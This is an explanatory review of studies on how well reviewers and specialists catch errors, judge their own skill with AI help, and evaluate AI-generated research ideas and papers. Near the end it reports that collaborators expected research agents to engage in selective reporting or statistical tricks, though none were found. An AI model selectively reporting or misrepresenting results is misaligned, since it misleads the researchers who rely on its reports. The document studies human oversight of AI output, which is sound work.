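These figures measure how often the committees disagreed, not how often they made errors. The committees were choosing papers for a conference, so they also judged how new and interesting the work was, and competent people can differ about that. Many papers were close to the acceptance threshold. Disagreement falls to 16 percent if a weak acceptance is counted as agreeing with a rejection, and a near-miss as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance. Even co-authors, who presumably knew their papers well, disagreed about a third of the time when the organisers asked them to rank the papers they had written together.

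Agreement would be a poor measure of accuracy even if reviewers looked only for errors. Suppose, as in the first worked example, that half of all papers contain one flaw and that reviewers never raise false alarms. Two reviewers with the same detection rate *d* read the papers independently. They disagree only when one finds a flaw that the other misses, so the share of papers on which they agree is

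1 − 2*p*·*d*(1 − *d*),

where *p* is again the share of papers with a flaw.

| Detection rate of each reviewer | Papers on which they agree |
|---|---|
| 80% | 84% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 20% | 84% |
| 0% | 100% |

Reviewers who find 20 percent of flaws agree with each other exactly as often as reviewers who find 80 percent, because two reviewers also agree when both miss a flaw. Two reviewers who find no flaws always agree. A checker whose colleagues always confirm her verdicts could therefore be in any of these rows, except perhaps the middle ones.

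Disagreement can be more informative, because when one committee finds a real flaw and the other accepts the paper, the second has missed or misjudged the flaw. After such disagreements at NeurIPS, the organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered a flaw in each to be fatal. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, much as the mathematicians had, and the conference eventually accepted both papers.

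The two committees also reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous. A researcher who gets the same opinion of an AI-written paper from three colleagues might have gotten the opposite opinion from three others.

### Errors that survived real review

Errors in published papers are another kind of evidence, because both the authors and the reviewers missed them. The automated checker described in *To Err Is Human* flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Its developers examined each one and confirmed 263, or 83 percent.

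Many of these mistakes are minor. One paper gives the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. A reviewer may well notice such a slip and not bother to report it. Other mistakes are serious. In a 2020 paper on optimal control, an invalid step in a proof undermined three of the four main theoretical results. A 2021 paper on neural networks that process graphs claimed that two different graphs could never get the same representation, but the researcher who examined this claim constructed two that do.

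The checker and the researchers each classified the confirmed mistakes as substantive or minor. Substantive mistakes were those that could change a result or mislead a reader in a way that isn't obvious.

| | Checker called it substantive | Checker called it minor |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers called it substantive | 62 | 24 |
| Researchers called it minor | 14 | 163 |

Both called 163 of the 263 mistakes minor and 62 substantive, and they disagreed about the other 38. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about some mistakes, so the number of substantive errors depends on who classifies them.

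The researchers picked the 60 papers at random from those in which the checker had already flagged a potentially substantive mistake, so the 60 are not typical. In the full sample of 2,500 papers, the checker flagged at least one such mistake in 24 percent of papers from the ICLR conference, 31 percent from NeurIPS and 36 percent from the journal TMLR. Nobody confirmed most of those flags. The checker also found only 60 percent of the mistakes the researchers planted to test it.

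This evidence shows that serious mistakes in proofs can pass review at leading conferences, where many of the reviewers do similar research themselves. It doesn't give a detection rate for the original reviewers, because that would also require counting the mistakes they caught and the authors then fixed, which no longer appear in the published versions.

Natural errors also help answer an objection Litvak raised about his own experiment, that planted errors may be unlike real ones. An author's own mistake tends to fit the rest of the paper, because the author believed it while writing. A planted error can clash with the surrounding text, which makes it easier to spot, or be so artificial that no sensible reviewer would think to look for it. A few BMJ reviewers searched the literature, found the original papers, realised that errors had been planted and then looked harder. The one available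 comparison suggests that the use of planted errors does not fully explain the low detection rates. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in real randomised trials. These were mostly omissions, however, which may be harder to notice than a wrong number.

### Skill and effort

A reviewer can miss an error because she couldn't have recognised it or because she didn't look hard enough, and the experiments mostly don't distinguish between the two. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to apply the 30 percent figure to herself, because if the reviewers mainly lacked effort, she can do better by taking more time.

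There is good reason to suspect that reviewers missed some errors through lack of effort. Those in the BMJ trial were unpaid and knew the papers were part of a study, not real submissions. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that they spent a little under two hours on each paper, whereas Gusev and Bernal Neira allowed three working days per paper. Schroter and colleagues also suspect that some reviewers stopped once they had found enough to justify rejecting the paper. A reviewer who found three fatal errors in an hour had little reason to look for the other six, so she may be better at finding errors than her score suggests.

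The clearest evidence that scrutiny varies comes from a trial by Emerson and colleagues. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) reports that 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals received one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the treatment made a difference. Reviewers found more errors in the version where it made no difference, and scored the methods section higher in the positive version, although the methods were the same. The versions were assigned randomly, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain these results. Reviewers seem to have been less critical of a result they found more welcome or more interesting. People checking an AI-generated paper could also be less critical if it reports a breakthrough in their own field.

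Other results suggest that lack of effort is only part of the problem. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, one group did not know it was in an experiment and treated the paper as a normal submission. Its scores did not differ significantly from the other groups', so the low scores were probably not due to people taking a test less seriously than real work. The earlier BMJ study of reviewers' backgrounds found that the time people said they had spent did not predict how good their reviews were. But time is an imperfect measure of effort, because a slow reader may be careful or may be struggling. The gain from training could reflect skill or effort, since the workshop and exercises taught people how to appraise a trial but may also have reminded them to make an effort.

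In the calculus experiment, by contrast, more effort would probably not have made the mathematicians agree, because the proof was short enough to read properly and those who had accepted it saw the objection.

An experiment could separate skill from effort by paying reviewers to spend several days on a paper and then showing them each planted error they had missed. A reviewer who immediately saw why it was wrong had the knowledge but needed more time or a prompt to look there, while one who still couldn't see the problem needed a colleague with different training. A researcher who intends to build on an AI-generated result has a stronger motive to check it than an unpaid referee, and may well find more than 30 percent of its errors.

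## Experiments on how AI help changes people's judgement of themselves

The reviewers in those experiments worked without AI, but someone checking an AI-written paper today can ask another AI system to explain a method or look for errors. She may well find more errors this way, but to know how far to trust the result, she has to judge how good she and the system are together. People don't seem to be any better at this than at judging themselves.

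### Logic problems with ChatGPT

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 American adults the 20 logic problems from Jansen and colleagues' large replication of the Dunning–Kruger experiment. Participants had ChatGPT open beside each problem and had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 and, at the end, estimated how many problems they had solved.

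On average they solved 13.0 and thought they had solved 16.5. The people whom Jansen and colleagues had tested without AI solved 9.5.

This first experiment took its comparison group from an older study and gave people no reason to estimate carefully. Fernandes and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 452 new people, some of whom worked without AI, and promised everyone extra money for an accurate estimate.

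| | ChatGPT, first experiment (246 people) | ChatGPT, second experiment (245 people) | No AI, second experiment (207 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate of problems solved | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence when right | 82.5 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence when wrong | 77.0 | 82.6 | 73.0 |

In the second experiment, people overestimated their scores by almost the same amount with ChatGPT as without it. They also distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person were compared at random, the person had been more confident in the right one about 62 percent of the time with ChatGPT and 61 percent without it. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the figure would be 50 percent.

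The claim that AI makes people overestimate themselves more comes from the first experiment, where the bias of ChatGPT users, as estimated by a statistical model, was about twice that of Jansen's participants. The second experiment is a better test because both groups had the same instructions and incentive, and it found no clear difference between them. Accounts of the study often leave this out. For example, the Finnish research institute HIIT titled its press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a research survey, cites the study as evidence that AI can reduce overconfidence, but the second experiment doesn't support that either.

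AI help can make a checker's verdicts more reliable and still leave her too confident in them, if she overestimates her ability as much as before. Suppose the help raises the share of flaws she catches from 30 to 50 percent, and she overestimates that share by 20 percentage points in both cases, roughly as people did on the logic problems. If half of all papers have one flaw and the rest have none, then when she finds nothing in a paper, the chance that it has a flaw is 33 percent, down from 41 percent without the help. She will put that chance at 23 percent, because she believes she catches 70 percent of flaws.

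Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which low scorers misjudge themselves more, disappeared among ChatGPT users. Their statistical model includes a measure of how poorly informed people are about their own skill, where 1 means no such pattern and higher values mean a stronger one. It was 1.01 with ChatGPT and 1.78 without in the first experiment, and 1.13 and 1.53 in the second. The pattern may have disappeared because of how ChatGPT changed the scores rather than because people knew themselves better. If most people copy ChatGPT's answers, they will score about the same, and the remaining differences will have little to do with skill. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT may have made people equally skilled without making them any more aware of their skill. In a simple comparison, the lowest-scoring group in the first experiment still overestimated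 their scores by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly did not score better, and they overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments, which would account for 4 percent of the variation. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the press release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the data don't show that one causes the other. People rated their own knowledge of AI, so those who think well of themselves may have rated both their knowledge and their scores highly. Still, these results give a checker no reason to think she will notice a language model's errors because she feels she knows how such models go wrong.

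### How the help could mislead

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) builds a broader argument on these experiments. Someone who writes a good analysis unaided usually understands it, so she can judge her understanding by the quality of what she wrote. With AI help, the analysis may improve a lot while her understanding improves only a little. If she keeps judging her understanding by the analysis, she will overrate it. Koch calls this "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling".

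Koch's paper synthesizes studies published up to March 2026 and contains no new data. Its central evidence that AI makes self-assessment worse is the work of Fernandes and colleagues, although their second experiment doesn't show this. But those experiments asked people how well they had done with ChatGPT, not how well they understood the problems. Someone could estimate her score with ChatGPT no less accurately than before and still be wrong about what she could do alone.

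Fluent text is one possible cause. Koch cites an experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people a language model's answers with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Koch thinks readers also mistake following a fluent explanation for understanding the subject. That is plausible and resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, but as Koch describes the experiment, it measured how much people trusted the answers, not how well they thought they understood the subject.

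In an experiment by Li and colleagues, which Koch also describes, people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence that an AI system expressed, and it stayed there after they stopped using the system. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not remove it. An epidemiologist who asks a confident AI reviewer about one survival model might therefore feel more confident in her own judgement when she reads the next one alone.

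Von Zahn and colleagues found that explanations improved people's judgement of their own knowledge when the explanations made clear how the model's reasoning differed from the person's. Someone checking AI-generated research could get some of this benefit by writing down what she thinks of a method before asking the AI about it, because she would then see where she and the AI disagree.

AI help may also remove the difficulty that makes people realize they don't know enough. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes studies in which instant, fluent answers weakened the signals that normally make people stop and check, especially in novices. For example, a reader who has an AI system explain a statistical method in ten seconds may never find out that she doesn't know it well, which she would have learned by struggling with it for an hour.

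The best evidence on how AI help affects self-judgement comes from a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. According to Koch, students who could get answers freely from an AI system did 48 percent better than the control group while practising mathematics, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) adds that the students did not recognise this decline. A second version of the system, which tutored students instead of giving them answers, raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm to exam results. The first group may have misjudged themselves because the AI removed the difficulty, but they had also practised less, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

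The third proposed cause is that people take credit for the AI's work. The answers that Fernandes and colleagues collected are mostly evidence against this. ChatGPT users in the first experiment estimated that they had solved 16.5 problems and would have solved 11.6 without it, so they credited ChatGPT with about 5. Their guess of 11.6 was too high, since people without AI solved fewer than 10. But the people who worked without AI in the second experiment gave an even higher estimate of their own scores, 13.6.

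ChatGPT users seem mainly to have overrated ChatGPT. On average, they guessed that it would have solved about 18 of the 20 problems alone, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. (A few recorded guesses must have been above 20, which is impossible, but groups whose guesses look normal also averaged about 18.) When the researchers asked how they had used it, 145 of the 246 described relying on it heavily, often by copying the question in and accepting the answer. Someone who copies every answer from a system that she thinks is right 90 percent of the time will think that she got about 90 percent right, even if she doesn't overrate her own ability.

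The 31 people who described ChatGPT as a partner, in phrases such as "we did this", may have seen the credit as shared. On average, they estimated that they had solved 18.2 problems, compared with 16.8 among those who relied on it heavily, though both groups scored about 13. Fernandes and colleagues found no clear difference between ways of using ChatGPT, and 31 people are too few to show whether there is one.

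If the main problem is that people overrate the AI, a checker would do better to find out how often the system she uses is wrong about the kind of question she asks than to reflect on her own competence, which will help her little.

### Whether expertise protects

Most people in these experiments had no special training in logic. Specialists might judge their work with AI more accurately, because they can check the system's answers against their own knowledge.

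A survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) gives some support to this idea. They asked 319 people who use AI at work about 936 occasions when they had used it. According to Koch, people who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. However, both the confidence and the critical thinking are self-reported. A person who considers herself skilled will probably also describe herself as a critical reader, whether or not she finds more errors. To learn what people did, researchers need some record of it. In *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), a study of students who worked with an AI teaching partner, the conversation transcripts are the only evidence of how students engaged, rather than how they said they did.

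A trial with professional programmers shows how far off such reports can be. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19 percent longer than the others.

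These developers knew their projects very well, so lack of expertise can't easily explain the mistake. But developers never do the same task both with and without AI, so years of work on the code couldn't teach them how the two compare. The trial was also about speed, and a developer who misjudges how long a task took may still judge correctly whether the code works.

The slowdown in the first trial is now out of date, but the trial remains evidence that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. In February 2026, METR reported early results from a second experiment, in which developers from the first trial were an estimated 18 percent faster with AI and newly recruited ones 4 percent faster. Both estimates were consistent with AI having no effect. METR considered both unreliable, partly because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

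Radiology is useful for this research because someone can often establish the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both classified about 80 percent correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists classified 20 percent correctly and very experienced ones 46 percent. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists did far worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones.

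In *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI help improved some radiologists' readings and made others' worse. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools didn't reliably predict whose readings would improve, so radiologists couldn't have used their background to tell whether the help was making them worse. Both studies used older systems that give a short verdict on an image. A language model can also give reasons for its verdict, which might make its errors easier to spot or more persuasive.

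*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI that included how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others, so the course evidently did not fully protect them from bad advice. The trial does not show whether they felt less sure about the cases with bad advice, and a checker would need that doubt to know when to look again.

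Using AI may also reduce people's actual expertise. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which experienced endoscopists who had worked with AI for months found fewer adenomas (growths that can become cancer) without it than before. Specialists who still judge themselves by how well they did before using AI could then be overconfident.

### Researching an AI's answer before accepting it

In most of these experiments people had little time and could not look anything up, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people much more opportunity to check. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law, and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The freelancers first said how likely they thought each answer was, then read an answer and explanation from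 GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgement.

Half of the freelancers also received research guidelines, a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the guidelines gave correct answers 73 percent of the time, and those without them 74 percent. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so anyone who accepted all its answers without doing any research would have done as well.

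On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. This also happened in a later group that received $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues think that people grew surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they confirmed any of its claims. One Lojban question shows how this could happen. Freelancers had to choose the better of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both translations began with the same words for "at the funeral, I", and according to GPT-4 they differed only in whether the person could cry or scream. The guidelines nevertheless suggested looking up the opening words. A freelancer who did so might have found that GPT-4 was right about them, but this wouldn't have shown which translation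 was better.

The epidemiologist could make the same mistake with the kidney study. She might confirm that it included 40,000 patients, that its references exist and that its tables add up. She would probably feel more confident in the paper, but these checks would come out the same whether or not the hospital had changed its creatinine test, so they wouldn't help her detect that problem.

The guidelines may have failed because they were poor. Experts judged that only about 40 percent of the questions in them would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. The freelancers may also have lacked the background to understand what they found. Better guidelines from a stronger model might have helped them, so the experiment doesn't rule out that AI advice on checking can work.

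It also doesn't clearly show that seeing GPT-4's answer hurt. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and got 73 percent right on average, about the same as everyone else. But the best two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers, and the worst two scored 50 and 58 percent. Seeing the answers may have pulled everyone's score towards GPT-4's, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, but it's worth testing.

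Freelancers who reported experience with medicine, law or invented languages did not do significantly better. This is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because the analysis measured the effect of medical experience across all the questions, including those on law and Lojban. Averaging could easily have hidden an advantage limited to the surgery questions.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment, in which people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Those who did well may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. A person who checks answers this way adds only knowledge the model lacks, so she will add less as models improve.

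Their own first study had a more hopeful result. In it, 192 people each questioned an AI system about four problems, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This half did no better overall than the others, but they were more accurate when the AI's preferred answer was wrong. Someone checking a paper could likewise ask for the best argument against its conclusion, though they would need to be able to judge that argument.

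### Telling people how they have used AI

The last experiment tried to change people's habits by telling them about their own behaviour. Maier and colleagues had 704 people in Britain practise fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. During practice, most could consult an AI assistant that gave hints unless they asked for the full answer. After each problem, some people received metacognitive feedback, a short message describing how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to watch for in their own understanding. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help, and some had both the feedback and the point reductions.

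| | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct answers on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

People who received feedback asked for full answers less often and scored about five percentage points higher on the test, or about a third of a question out of six. Using points had no detectable effect on either outcome.

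People got better at fractions and used the assistant less, but the feedback did not significantly change how accurately they judged their own scores. They also saw the correct solution after every practice problem, which a person checking research usually can't expect.

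## Studies in which specialists judged AI-generated research

Experiments on how well people judge their own knowledge mostly use questions with known answers. When specialists judge AI-generated research in their own field, their verdict can often be compared only with another specialist's.

### Rating ideas before anyone has tried them

The best-known early study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), compared research ideas from people with ideas from a language model. All the ideas were about prompting, or finding better ways to instruct language models. Forty-nine researchers wrote one idea each. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style. In a small test, specialists could not tell the rewritten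 AI ideas from the human ones.

Seventy-nine specialists reviewed AI and human research ideas without knowing which were which. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers thought of theirs on the spot.

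The reviewers barely agreed about which ideas were good. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other group put these ideas in the same half 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 66 percent in the NeurIPS experiment with two committees and 71.9 percent among reviewers of language-model papers submitted to ICLR 2024.

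The reviewers of ideas rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 on average, the same as ICLR reviewers of finished papers, even though they had no results to go by. The two groups may have used the scale differently, and the matching averages don't show that either group's confidence was accurate. Still, a reviewer who relied on her confidence would not have noticed that ideas are harder to judge than finished papers.

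### Carrying the ideas out

People can find out whether a prompting method works by trying it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and gave each a randomly chosen idea from the earlier study. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight specialists then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether a person or the AI had thought of each idea.

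| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but with only 43 ideas, that difference could be due to chance. The larger drop suggests that the first reviewers had expected too much of the AI ideas.

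Some of the drop is probably regression to the mean. The 24 AI ideas in the follow-up had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness in the first study, where the average for AI ideas was about 5.5. The 19 human ideas had scored 4.8, compared with an average of 5.1 for human ideas. A second rating would therefore have narrowed the gap even if nobody had run an experiment. But the AI ideas had started only half a point above average, which can't account for a fall of nearly two points.

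The first reviewers had no results to look at. In their written comments, they often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would then be, and one wrote that everything depended on the experiments. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement (0.85) and barely with how feasible they thought the project was (0.10). The later reviewers nearly always discussed the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before.

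Some of the AI ideas proved impractical as written. Six required people to rate the output. One of these needed native speakers of several languages, and a reviewer had praised that plan as a possible major contribution. The researchers who carried out the six ideas replaced the human raters with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out all six did not change the main result. A researcher working on another AI idea discovered that the data it relied on did not exist.

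The correlation between an idea's scores before and after the experiments measures whether reviewers could pick out the individual ideas that would succeed, which the averages don't show. For effectiveness, it was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For excitement, it was −0.32 among the AI ideas, so those rated more exciting beforehand tended to score lower afterward. With 24 ideas, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so none of these figures is strong evidence by itself. The true value behind the 0.17 could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.25 to 0.54.

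The first scores may have predicted results poorly partly because they were noisy. Only two to four people scored each idea, and they disagreed so much that their average would be a weak predictor even if some of them were good judges. A researcher deciding which AI-generated idea deserves three months of her time still couldn't tell whether she is one of the good judges. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of what current models propose, but reviewers may well still find it hard to foresee results.

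### Copied ideas that looked original

A high novelty score is only informative if the reviewer would have recognised an old idea. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked specialists to look for plagiarism in research documents generated with a program that Si and colleagues had released for producing proposals. The specialists found significant levels of plagiarism, which automatic detectors were inadequate for identifying. Some of the copied work that Gupta and Pruthi describe had already passed several rounds of filtering and expert review.

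An ordinary reviewer can miss this kind of copying because the text itself may be new. Suppose a proposal describes a method in which a language model answers a question, rates its own certainty and tries again whenever the rating is low. An earlier paper might have described the same steps for legal questions, while the proposal applies them to medical ones under a new name, with no matching sentences. Someone who had read the earlier paper might recognise the method at once, but to anyone else it would look like a coherent new idea.

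Ideas therefore seem more novel to a reviewer who doesn't know the related work, and she can't tell from that impression that she is missing something. The reviewers in the 2024 study spent about half an hour on each review, and in 80 of their 298 reviews they linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new. In the other 218, they may have searched and found nothing, or may not have searched. The scores in those reviews therefore don't show whether an idea was original or a well-disguised copy of earlier work.

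People who have been told to look for plagiarism may be too quick to see it, since most research resembles earlier work. But once a specialist names the source, others can compare the two documents and decide for themselves. A confirmed case is therefore good evidence that the earlier reviewers missed something. A search that finds no source is much weaker evidence that an idea is original.

### Authors who judged an AI's attempt at their own question

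*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agent wrote. Because they had spent months on the same questions, they ought to be about as well qualified to judge it as anyone can be.

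One question was whether the personality traits of a language model can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become much less accurate on new data. The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, with a confidence of 4 out of 5. They gave the alarm paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection, with a confidence of 5 out of 5. The researchers repeated the alarm task with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways.

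Much of the work looked good at first. The agents' literature search impressed both authors, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, supplied code to reproduce every result and described the limitations at length. The authors' objections were mostly about what the experiments could show.

| Objection | What a reader needs in order to see it |
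|---|---|
| Personality: the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | Careful reading |
| Personality: the agent picked five traits by hand, and the results did not extend to ten | Careful reading |
| Personality: there was no comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions | Experience with such experiments |
| Personality: small, home-made training data probably explain why harmful behaviour did not appear | Having tried to produce that behaviour |
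| Alarm: after a few signals failed, the agent concluded that no signal of that type could work | Careful reading |
| Alarm: the main text and an appendix describe different versions of the alarm | Careful reading |
| Alarm: the recommended method is nearly the same as published ones | Knowledge of the literature |
| Alarm: the agent wrote its own version of a rival method whose code was public | Knowledge of the rival method, or a quick search |

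Kirgis and colleagues did not classify the objections by the knowledge they require, and some rows are open to dispute. But they compared the authors' reviews with those the agents had received from an AI reviewer while they worked. The AI reviewer had raised many of the same points, including the hand-picked traits, the doubtful word count and the general conclusion drawn from a few failures. Few of the main flaws, then, were visible only to someone who had done the study. The authors' advantage was more in knowing which flaws were fatal. The AI reviewer had listed these among many small complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

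Reviewers' own research experience seems to have mattered most for judging negative results. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, wrote that the signals the agent had tried don't work in his experience either. A reader without that experience could not have known whether the signals were useless or the agent had tested them badly. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, knew that the harmful behaviour the agent was looking for is hard to produce, so he learned very little from the agent's failure to produce it. A reader who has never attempted such an experiment doesn't know how often it misses an effect that exists.

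The same closeness can also bias a reviewer. Africa remarked, in a comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. Only an author could say so, but an open question can have good answers that its first investigators did not think of. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they were co-authors of the study itself. Its core team discloses that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases probably did not cause the rejections, because so many of the flaws are plain from the reviews and the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance either. (It might have rejected good papers too, since it never saw one.)

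The more serious limitation is that both papers were easy to reject, so they can't show whether an author would catch a single subtle error in an otherwise good AI-generated paper. Also, nobody checked what these authors had overlooked.

Before the results came in, Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy what they expected from the agents. Most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, and most expected selective reporting or similar statistical tricks. But the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug, and the researchers found no hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. A checker with those expectations might have spent her time confirming that the numbers were real, and been reassured to find that they were.

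### Scientists who checked answers about their own papers

Scientists overlook errors in AI answers even when the answers are about their own papers. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question an AI system about their own publications and assess its answers. The researchers and three experienced scientists drew up a list of 20 kinds of error from 68 questions and answers. They then watched ten other scientists do the same task and showed them the list.

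One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. A developer of language models noticed that the answer lacked important details, but didn't know what they were or why they mattered. The scientist saw that it had left out the main early test, which had produced most of the lessons for improving the array, and classed this as an error of chronology.

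Scientists readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers without help. They tested whether the system used technical terms precisely, and some reflected on how they judged its answers. The list of errors appeared to help them find more problems, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. Having written the papers, they knew enough to recognise these errors but had not thought to look for them. The evidence is tentative because there were only ten scientists and a second look might have helped even without the list. The scientists also cared about different kinds of error, so each may have tended to miss particular kinds.

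### What agreement between specialists is worth

Researchers often treat agreement between specialists as a sign that their judgement is good enough to serve as a standard. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) shows how much this agreement depends on how it is measured. Seven specialists in fields such as oncology and virology appraised 24 published papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three of them answered each question about each paper. The papers reported research done by humans, so the study is relevant to AI-generated research only for what it shows about specialists.

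On 310 of 336 multiple-choice items, or 92 percent, at least two of the three specialists gave the same answer. That sounds like near-consensus, but three people will often produce a matching pair by accident. Suppose that a question has three possible answers, and that each specialist ignores the paper and picks them with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. All three will give different answers only

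6 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 8.4 percent

of the time, so at least two will agree on 91.6 percent of items.

Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the same multiple-choice questions, alpha was 0.34. In other words, the specialists disagreed about two-thirds as often as they would have by chance. The researchers considered alpha misleading with only three people per item, because one dissenting answer changes it a lot, and they designed their own measures instead. That is a reasonable worry about single items, but it doesn't turn the 92 percent into strong evidence of consensus.

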